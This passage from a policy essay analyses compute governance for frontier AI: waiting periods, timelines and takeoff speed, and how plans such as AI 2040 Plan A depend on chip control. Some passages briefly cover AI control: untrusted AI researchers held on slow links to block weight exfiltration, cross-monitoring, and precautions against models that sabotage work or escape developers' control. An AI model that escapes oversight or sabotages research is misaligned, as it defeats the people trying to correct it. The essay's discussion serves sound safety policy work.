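| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait would use up much of the American lead, and perhaps all of it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the shorter wait of 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from an extremely dangerous AI, which he considers optimistic, and six such waits would total 12 weeks.

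Companies can also drop voluntary rules when the rules start to hurt them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic presents its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Outside evaluators could reveal when a company stopped complying, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given them the same access as an employee, partly to protect intellectual property. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law requiring waiting periods and evaluators. Amodei still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," and rather than cap compute, he would block models that pass capability thresholds without better safeguards.

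Other measures would make losing the race less painful. Under a windfall clause, a developer promises to share any extraordinarily large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model. If sharing cut enmity from 1 to 0.5, a leader 0.3 ahead could double its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. A windfall clause seems better suited to companies than to countries, because a share of the profits wouldn't relieve a government's fear of military domination.

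*The IAEA Solution* analyzes a bargain that might suit countries better. The lagging country gives up one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Each side has a reason to keep its word as long as it values what the other provides. But when being first is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

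Congress could also require a waiting period whose length depends on the size of the lead. If assessors put the lead over China at eight months, developers might have to wait 90 days; if the lead fell to three months, they might have to wait only 14 days. Companies would know in advance that being cautious wouldn't make the country lose its lead, and the government would have to explain any decision to go faster. The assessors would need access to intelligence on unreleased Chinese models and would have to be independent of companies that would profit from making China look closer than it was.

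## How do AI timelines and takeoff speed change what compute controls are worth?

A law tying waiting periods to the lead over China could take years to pass, and other compute controls need hardware that nobody has built. These controls will be worth little if dangerous AI arrives before they are ready. Once they are ready, their value also depends on takeoff, especially on whether AI systems can rapidly improve AI without a growing supply of chips.

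### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), by the same three forecasters, shortened their timelines slightly.

The November change was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather have a research staff of only AI systems than the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

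Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. That means AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7-fold. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November.

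The finding relies on one company's data, and outsiders can't check most of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmarks also favor tasks that are easy to grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points to OpenAI's record of the work its models do inside the company. Between June and October, the length of task the models could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the best-known forecasts predicted.

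These objections make 2027 uncertain, but it is still too likely to ignore. Much later dates are also possible. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a slowdown in compute growth alone delays some capabilities by seven years.

### What could be ready by 2027

The table compares the claimed preparation times, assuming that work on each control starts in December 2026.

| Control | Claimed preparation time | Ready by |
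|---|---|---|
| Order to withdraw a public model | Hours, as with Fable 5 | Now |
| November rule on exports and rented compute | 90 days for existing data centers to get licenses | Early 2027 |
| Domestic pacing rules enforced by auditors | Days under an emergency law; 4 to 6 years under an ordinary one | Between now and 2032 |
| Inspections of a halt at declared sites | Months, once both countries agree | 2027 at the earliest |
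| Checks on what data centers compute | 5 years of serious work (Harack and colleagues) | Late 2031 |
| Verification features in most chips | 5.5 to 8 years (Ansari) | Mid-2032 to late 2034 |

If AI research is fully automated in 2027, the last two controls will arrive at least four years too late. Verification chips would miss that date even if they were in production within two years, as the optimists cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board expect. Governments would have to rely on existing legal powers, auditors, and cruder inspections than they would like.

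They would also face a large stock of chips that they could no longer refuse to sell. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, nearly 40 percent of the compute running a year from now is running already. Existing factories will make most of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. That is more compute than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

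Stopping new chip deliveries could still help. Suppose a freeze held frontier training compute constant for a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled. In that year, developers would make only as much progress as they usually make in about 5 months, at the normal rate of 15-fold a year, so the freeze would delay them by about 7 months. But the leading labs could avoid much of this delay by outbidding other users for existing chips. To prevent this, a government would need power over chips already in use.

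Short timelines also leave less time to recognize a danger sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months later. A conditional halt that took four months to trigger would be of little use in a takeoff that lasted a year.

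### What another decade would do to compute limits

If dangerous AI is a decade away, every control in the table could be ready in time. But developers would also have that decade to learn to do more with less compute, which would weaken limits measured in FLOP.

Estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed to reach a given level of performance differ partly because they cover different stages of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. The usual figure, 3x a year, covers only pretraining and means that developers need a third as much compute as the year before. Two estimates that cover every stage of training are 3.5x and 10x a year, with a midpoint of about 6x on a logarithmic scale.

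Estimates of 16x to 60x a year measure how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone else has demonstrated it, so they include the benefits of copying. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in 7 to 10 months. One real case makes this more plausible. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Yet Z.ai's best model was only 6 to 7 months behind on cyber capabilities. This kind of progress would slow if the leaders stopped.

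The next table shows how the slower rates would affect a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. At present, 16 H100s running at a third of peak speed would need about 300 years for that much training.

| Efficiency growth a year | FLOP needed after 5 years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
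|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4 × 10²³ | 15 months | 4.2 |
| 6x | 1.3 × 10²² | 2 weeks | 2.6 |
| 10x | 10²¹ | 1 day | 2.0 |

The last column shows when the capability could be trained with less compute than MIRI's draft treaty bans. At 6x a year, the 16 H100s that the treaty would let anyone own unregistered could repeat today's 10²⁶-FLOP training run in two weeks by late 2031. The thresholds in current laws weaken in the same way. A government could keep lowering its limits, but each reduction would cover more ordinary research and require inspecting more buildings.

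The erosion may be much slower for small clusters. Gundlach and colleagues, as summarized in the same paper, find that pretraining efficiency has grown 2.5x a year at the frontier but only 1.5x a year at small scale. After five years of 1.5x growth, the run would still take 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would keep 16 H100s busy for 40 years. People with small clusters, which are the easiest to hide, may therefore benefit least from better algorithms. Strict limits could change this, because researchers who lost access to large clusters would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on small ones.

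Export controls lose less of their value over time than fixed limits do. An older CNAS report estimated that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, as both algorithms and hardware improve. A country cut off from new hardware would still get the better algorithms, but it would fall further behind a rival that had both. The disadvantage lasts only until the country can make good chips itself, and if timelines are long, China's chipmakers would have much more time to catch up.

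Slower growth in compute could also delay the spread of chips with verification features. Epoch AI thinks that after the next few years, continued scaling would require an economic transformation. If the world's stock of compute grew only 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold, chips with these features would make up 65 percent of it after four years, compared with 98 percent. A government that wants the features everywhere by the late 2030s has good reason to introduce them while companies are still buying chips quickly.

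### Can AI research speed itself up without more chips?

Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems can find better algorithms. Some researchers think this loop could produce a very fast takeoff on the chips that labs already have. Others think it would soon stall because testing new ideas uses a lot of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in chips or human staff. In their model, this happens if

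r × u × c > 1

where r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, and c is the number of points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). They estimate that r is about 1, since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and that c is about 6.5. The loop therefore accelerates if each extra point increases research effort by more than 15 percent.

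For example, suppose efficiency doubles, which adds about 4.5 points. Because new ideas have become harder to find, research effort must then double to keep progress at the same pace. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, 4.5 points nearly double it, and the loop can just about sustain itself. If each point raises it by 9 percent, effort grows by only about half and progress slows.

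Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, in the recent past, each one-point gain in a model's score has raised engineers' productivity by 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later said that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point has been increasing.

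By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated the gain at about 12-fold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken literally, a rise from 4-fold to 12-fold would exceed the 15 percent threshold if the newer model were less than about eight points ahead. But METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. Total research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, because research needs compute as well as people.

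How much the need for compute limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The table shows total research effort, as a multiple of its original level, if AI makes the number of researchers 100 times larger. It uses a standard economic formula that gives researchers and compute for experiments equal weight.

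| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with the same compute for experiments | Effort with half the compute for experiments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 2.0x | 1.0x | 50% |
| 1 | 10x | 7.1x | 29% |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 30x | 29x | 5% |

If researchers can't easily replace experiments with thought, multiplying their number by 100 only doubles the pace of progress, and a government could cancel that gain by halving the compute for experiments. If they can easily do so, a cap on experiments barely slows them down.

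But AI systems that do research need chips too. If they make up nearly all of a lab's researchers, halving the lab's total compute halves both their number and the experiments they can run, so research effort falls by half at any of the three elasticities. A cap on total research compute, like the AI Futures Project's 5 percent cap, is therefore safer than a cap on training or experiments alone. It would limit research less if developers found ways to run more of these AI researchers on each chip.

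### The evidence on each side

The best direct estimate of how well researchers can substitute for compute weakly favors a takeoff without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, researchers and compute are strong substitutes. But if progress depends on experiments near the size of frontier models, compute may remain a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

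How companies spend their compute suggests that experiments are hard to do without. Only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, which have far less compute and more reason to save it. But companies chose this mix when human researchers were scarce. Companies with thousands of AI researchers might put more thought into each experiment and run fewer.

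Tests of AI agents give another reason to expect a stall. METR researchers had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers' returns declined much less. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that can only pick the low apples. A more capable agent can find harder improvements, so this limit may not last.

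METR's study of Anthropic is the strongest evidence that the loop already matters. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because it has changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. The study does not show that Anthropic's research would have accelerated on a fixed stock of chips.

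Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself. Two of them wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. A government planning compute controls should prepare for both possibilities. It should also expect a slower loop, in which a company that sells better AI can use the revenue to buy more chips. Limits on chip sales would directly interrupt that slower loop.

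### Which controls keep their value

The table combines the two uncertainties.

| | Takeoff possible on existing chips | Takeoff held back by compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous AI in 1 to 3 years** | Powers to halt or reallocate running chips; caps on all research compute; limits on using new models for AI research; security for model weights | The same powers, plus caps on experiments and limits on new chip sales |
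| **Dangerous AI in 10 years or more** | A registry and verification hardware; an agreement to stop before automated research; checks for hidden clusters and banned research | Nearly all controls, including export limits on chips and chipmaking machines, if governments update thresholds and include new chip suppliers |

Compute controls are most useful if timelines are long and takeoff is slow. Governments then have time to build good tools, and a developer that breaks the rules needs many chips for a long time, which gives inspectors a chance to detect the violation. The main danger is complacency, since a threshold that nobody updates could become useless before anyone needs it.

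The top left cell is the hardest case for compute controls. New restrictions on chip sales would come too late to have much effect on a takeoff that ran on existing chips, although past restrictions would still limit how many AI researchers a rival could run. A secret project would also need fewer chips to become dangerous, and the response window in Gan's model would shrink further. A government could still slow the leading companies by taking away most of their research compute, because even very efficient AI researchers need compute to run. But it would have to act before takeoff was far along, even if a month of delay would be more valuable later.

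Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and wants the United States to tighten its export controls before then. Tighter controls would help more if compute limits takeoff. Ending all chip smuggling and renting by Chinese companies would lengthen China's lag by an estimated 4 to 5 months, a useful gain on either timeline. If takeoff is possible on existing chips, American control over American data centers matters more, and tighter export controls don't provide that.

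The powers needed in the top row are also cheap to prepare and would be useful in the bottom row. A government that can order a halt, knows where the large clusters are and has trained auditors would lose little if dangerous AI took another decade to arrive. Verification hardware is a riskier investment, because it would be useless in a 2027 takeoff. But a government that waited for timelines to become clear would lose years of development, and the hardware's estimated cost is small compared with that of the data centers it would monitor. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue between the United States and China to prepare verification measures and having national AI institutes build the technical skills together, both of which can start before anyone agrees to limits.

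Governments could also try to find out which column they are in. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a survey in which labs ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone brought most of the gain, caps on experiments would not be worth much. Companies might prefer not to publish the answers, as when Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence for fear of helping its competitors, but they could give them to a government in confidence.

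## How much do published plans for superintelligence depend on compute?

Published plans for superintelligence range from treaties that would control nearly every AI chip in the world to proposals that would not control chips at all. A simple way to test how much each plan depends on compute is to ask what would be left of it if compute governance stopped working. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed plan and uses compute for the most purposes, so this section starts with it.

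### What Plan A proposes

AI 2040 Plan A, published in July 2026, argues that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. It assumes that American leaders act wisely and that China behaves as it really would, as *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* explains. Its authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent. Even then, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox.

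In the scenario, the United States offers China a deal in 2029, when AI companies are about a year from superintelligence. The two countries declare their data centers and stop all training, so chips may only run existing models. They also take joint control of new chips. Nvidia, Huawei and the few factories that make their designs may ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they comply.

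The governments then trace the chips already sold and move them to licensed data centers that the other country can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring equipment for these sites to take one or two years to build. Harack and colleagues expect similar checks to take five years of serious work, so the governments might have to keep the simpler ban on training for longer than planned.

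When training resumes, companies must publish their algorithms, training methods and experiments, but they keep customers' conversations private and don't release the models' weights. Each country regulates its own companies, but the two governments agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. Countries that join get a share of the compute. The group predicts that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

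In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling once it reaches roughly the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of AI systems then work on alignment. Researchers don't assume they can trust these systems, so they keep them in data centers with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and have AI from other companies and countries monitor them. The group doesn't expect such precautions to contain a superintelligence, so it wants the alignment work finished before one is built.

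Around 2040, if researchers are convinced that the AI systems are aligned, governments give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to set policy. The scenario then proceeds to superintelligence. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue.

In this plan, compute determines how fast AI progresses. It also provides evidence of cheating, which each country could punish by destroying the other's data centers. Governments would use tradable compute permits to stop their economies from more than doubling in a year.

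The group also considered a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S. It doubts that a shutdown treaty would last and would rather use the time for safety research with AI's help. But Nate Soares of MIRI, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, predicts that people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI down.

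### Who decides what is safe

Plan A describes in detail how countries would see each other's compute but is vague about how they would settle disagreements. It would ban training practices that most countries considered unsafe, with countries "weighted by bargaining clout." *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results than power alone would.

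A better procedure is hard to design. Two members can't form a majority if they disagree, and each country would object to a third that might vote with its rival. MIRI's draft treaty creates an executive council, but the council would start with the same two members and could also deadlock. The AI Futures Project debated how much structure to include and decided that countries could handle disputes case by case. That might be good enough once an agreement is working, but it is less helpful for getting one signed, because each government would have to make its data centers vulnerable to the other without knowing how they would resolve a dispute.

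Even a good procedure wouldn't guarantee good decisions. Monitoring can show that a company trained a certain model, but someone has to judge whether the evidence of its safety is sound. Regulators may be too lenient with a company they rely on for expertise, or with a project their president wants. The plan acknowledges this concern, and the failure it treats as most worrying is a harmful AI design that gets through every safeguard.

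Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, asked whether its proponents knew how the Chinese state works. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that all the evidence behind a decision would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work. Publication would make mistakes easier to find, at least where experts can safely criticize officials, but it can't force an official to change a decision. Control over compute doesn't solve this problem either, because it only lets governments stop a model after they have recognized the danger.

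### The surveillance objection

Under Plan A, inspectors would monitor data centers partly through taps on their optical cables. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could use these taps to read nearly everything people ask AI to do, when most work goes through AI. Plan A would allow some compute to run with zero data retention, meaning nobody stores users' requests. But the worldwide limits are 100,000 H100-equivalents with full zero data retention, 100 million with a weaker version, and 100 billion without it. If the world used all of these allowances, only about one millionth of its compute would have full zero data retention.

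Astral Codex Ten compared the chip rules to those for addictive medicines and estimates that the chip rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. Nobody would need a license for a phone or laptop, since training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. This is a good reason not to fear that governments would inspect personal devices, but it doesn't address the taps.

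The AI Futures Project replies that an American president can already see what is happening in American data centers, for instance by using the Defense Production Act to take over a company. In its view, the taps would spread this power by letting the public and foreign governments see how companies train AI. But no president is known to have taken over an AI company under the act, and officials could abuse a permanent tap much more easily than a legal order that a company can challenge.

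The group also says the plan would still work if far more compute had zero data retention. That concession is more reassuring, but governments might not extend zero data retention that far. One commenter on the critique asks why China would agree to Plan A with privacy protections when it could have the same plan without them.

### The danger of adding chips

Plan A allows the world's compute to grow enormously, so if the deal broke down, the race that followed could be much faster than the one the deal had prevented. Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (Forethought) calculates the effect from Plan A's estimates, in which each tenfold increase in compute makes takeoff about five times as fast.

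| Year the deal collapses | Compute relative to 2030 | Length of a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100x | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000x | 14 hours |

The threat to destroy data centers is meant to prevent such a race. America's new data centers would be in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the rival could reach them, and the chips would need regular permission from the rival to keep running. But if one country cheated, the other would have only days or hours to discover the breach, decide what to do and destroy the chips. The other country would lose its own data centers as well. Davidson thinks both countries would also have to lose their chip factories and much of their robot workforce, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. He doubts that a president would carry out the threat.

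China might be especially reluctant to destroy the data centers. By 2040 it would have 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States 35 percent. Each country would also keep in protected storage as much compute as it had before the deal, and the United States would have ten times as much there as China. Destroying everything else would therefore cut China's compute from over half of America's to a tenth. This makes China less likely to destroy the data centers to gain an advantage, a concern raised in the critique in *Is it Actually a Deal?*. It also makes China's threat to punish American cheating less believable.

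Davidson would start by freezing the stock of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. A government could add chips later if this didn't work, but would struggle to destroy valuable chips it had already built. The main drawbacks are that a covert project can copy algorithms more easily than chips, and that more efficient models may reason in ways people can't read.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a member of Lightcone, which helped produce Plan A, favored heavy restrictions on chip supply. He thought these alone might provide 15 to 30 more years. Both alternatives still rely on compute, but neither requires a president willing to destroy most of the economy.

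The bargain in Plan A may be its largest obstacle. The plan offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would find those concessions the hardest to accept. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

### How other plans use compute

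*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposes prohibiting superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would require licenses for large training runs and ban AI that can improve other AI or escape its developers' control, then extend these rules through a treaty.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, proposes capping both the compute used to train AI systems and the speed at which they run. He suggests limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for operation. About 50,000 H100 chips have that combined peak speed, and at a third of it they would take nearly a year to reach the training limit. A speed limit could restrain a system that stayed under the training limit but was dangerous because of the number of chips it ran on.

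Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ranks plans by how much political will they need in *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025). In Plan A, a strong international agreement provides about ten years of extra time. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for its companies. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead to work on safety without much government help, and in Plan D, only a small group inside the company takes the danger seriously. Greenblatt later helped write *AI 2040*, which uses the same letters with slightly different meanings.

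In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and don't share the premise that superintelligence may arrive soon. They doubt that governments can keep powerful models from spreading, and prefer to make society more resilient to harm, no matter who has the models.

The table compares these plans with Plan A, MIRI's draft treaty, *Superintelligence Strategy* and Amodei's proposals.

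| Plan | Job compute does | Power over compute it assumes | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Sets the pace, reveals cheating and deters it | Trace nearly all chips, audit data centers and disable them quickly | United States and China, then other countries |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Enforces a halt | Find and monitor even small clusters | United States and China, then all countries |
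| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Gives rivals something to watch and threaten; keeps chips from terrorists | See and sabotage foreign data centers; track chips | Rival major powers |
| *A Narrow Path* | Determines which training needs a license | Measure and approve large training runs | National governments, then a treaty body |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Caps the size and speed of AI systems | Account for compute used in training and operation | United States and China, then other countries |
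| Redwood's ranked plans | Central to Plan A, minor in Plans C and D | From international verification to none | Governments in Plans A and B; a company or its staff in C and D |
| Amodei's proposals | Protects the American lead | Deny China advanced chips | AI companies and Congress, then other governments |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience | Almost none | None | Regulators, companies and defenders against misuse |

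### Taking the lever away

The second table shows what would be left of each plan if governments could no longer tell who had compute or cut anyone off from it. This might happen if chips spread too widely, or if a better algorithm let people train dangerous models on ordinary hardware. The table also shows what would be left if the United States could control compute at home but not abroad.

| Plan | What fails without the lever | What survives or could replace it | If the lever works only at home |
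|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Proof of compliance, the shared ceiling and the threat to data centers | Published research; regulation of each country's own companies | About one year of delay instead of ten |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Limits on training and monitoring of chips | Research ban, interviews, whistleblowers and sanctions | A halt at home while rivals catch up |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Threats to data centers; chip tracking | Spying, corruption of rivals' models and security for weights | Little deterrence of rivals; some protection against terrorists |
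| *A Narrow Path* | Licenses based on training compute | Bans on AI that improves AI or can escape | National rules without the treaty |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Caps on training and operation | Legal liability and safety requirements | Caps on American companies only |
| Redwood's ranked plans | Plan A and much of Plan B | Precautions inside a company | Plans B, C and D |
| Amodei's proposals | Chip controls on China | Embedded evaluators, waiting periods and capability thresholds | Most domestic rules, with a shorter lead |
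| Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience | Almost nothing | Defenses against misuse and incident reporting | Almost no change |

Plan A depends on compute more than the table suggests, because it would publish AI research. Publication is fairly safe as long as a covert team lacks the chips to use what it reads. If the team didn't need many chips, the papers would give it most of what it needed. Governments would then have to abandon total research transparency, one of the plan's four founding principles, when the loss of compute monitoring had already made it harder for them to trust each other.

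One reader of the group's announcement wants to restrict research now, by letting only people with security clearances learn about advanced methods and having Chinese and American officials work in each other's labs. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would learn about any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could secretly use it. Secrecy therefore offers little protection against the two governments the deal is supposed to restrain, though it could keep such an algorithm from terrorists or start-ups.

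Without limits on compute, MIRI's draft treaty could keep its current approach, since it already bans dangerous research. But Scher and colleagues intended verification to be a key part of the agreement because the parties don't trust each other. If inspectors had no compute limits to check, they would have to find small research teams through interviews and whistleblowers, which is already the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

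Amodei's proposals depend less on compute governance. An evaluator inside a company can test a model whatever hardware trained it, and Congress can require a waiting period without knowing where any chips are. Without compute governance, though, there would be less time to carry out the proposals. If Chinese companies had received all the H200s they asked for, the estimated American lead would have been about half as long, and a president would have found it harder to justify a wait of 60 to 90 days.

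Greenblatt's Plans C and D barely need compute governance because a company can take the precautions itself, without government control over chips. Staff can restrict what a model can access and monitor it as if it were trying to sabotage their work. But the plans give the public no way to insist on those precautions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends least on control over compute, because they don't expect a sudden danger that only such control could stop. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure whether they or the AI Futures Project are right. He supports defensive work that would be useful either way, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. Mowshowitz agrees that these defenses are good but doesn't think they would be enough against superintelligence.

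Buterin also suggests that the two camps decide in advance which events, such as unemployment above 25 percent, would make skeptics more open to a slowdown. Skeptics could accept this because they don't expect those events to happen. But Kokotajlo argues that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's, so AI research could speed up dangerously before unemployment rose much. A test of how well AI does research would probably give an earlier warning.

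### A lever that works only at home

If the United States could control only its own compute, the plans that need many years would lose most of that time. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which is a tenth of the delay in Plan A. MIRI's draft would fare no better, since Scher and colleagues expect that another country would catch up within a couple of years even if China stopped too.

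In his July interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China somewhat too. Starting this way would also let auditors gain experience before there is a treaty. Greenblatt thinks partial versions of Plan A would be valuable because verification and strong transparency help a lot by themselves. Domestic rules could provide the transparency, but they would not show what Chinese developers were doing.

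The United States would have to avoid using up its lead before China answered. Slowing American development to half speed would leave twice as long for negotiations as halting it. China might also have reason to delay its answer. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that slowing America could be a goal in itself for China, which might welcome an American slowdown, or even sign an agreement and continue development in secret.

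Some domestic work could help extend compute governance abroad. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and AI companies to build a fully verifiable data center, and intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring another country's compute without its help. The data center could show Chinese officials what an inspection would involve before anyone asked them to accept one. Better intelligence would give the United States some warning of a large foreign project even if China refused inspections, but it wouldn't let anyone shut the project down.

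### What the substitutes need

Auditing and whistleblowing don't require anyone to count chips, but they are practical largely because frontier training needs so much compute that only a few big organizations can afford it. Five teams of auditors could watch the five leading developers, and a large project has many employees who might report a violation. If 500 small groups could train dangerous models, governments would have to find the groups first, and would then need a hundred times as many audit teams.

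Limits on research have a similar weakness. A government can ask a few large companies not to publish a method, but it would have much more trouble stopping thousands of researchers from discovering it independently. American rules on research also don't bind Chinese labs, and American auditors can't enter those labs without permission.

Defenses against misuse depend much less on how many people have powerful AI. A patched computer is harder to attack whether the attacker has one H100 or a million, and detecting a new virus early helps no matter who made it. But defenders have to anticipate the kind of attack, and a superintelligence might find one that nobody had prepared for.
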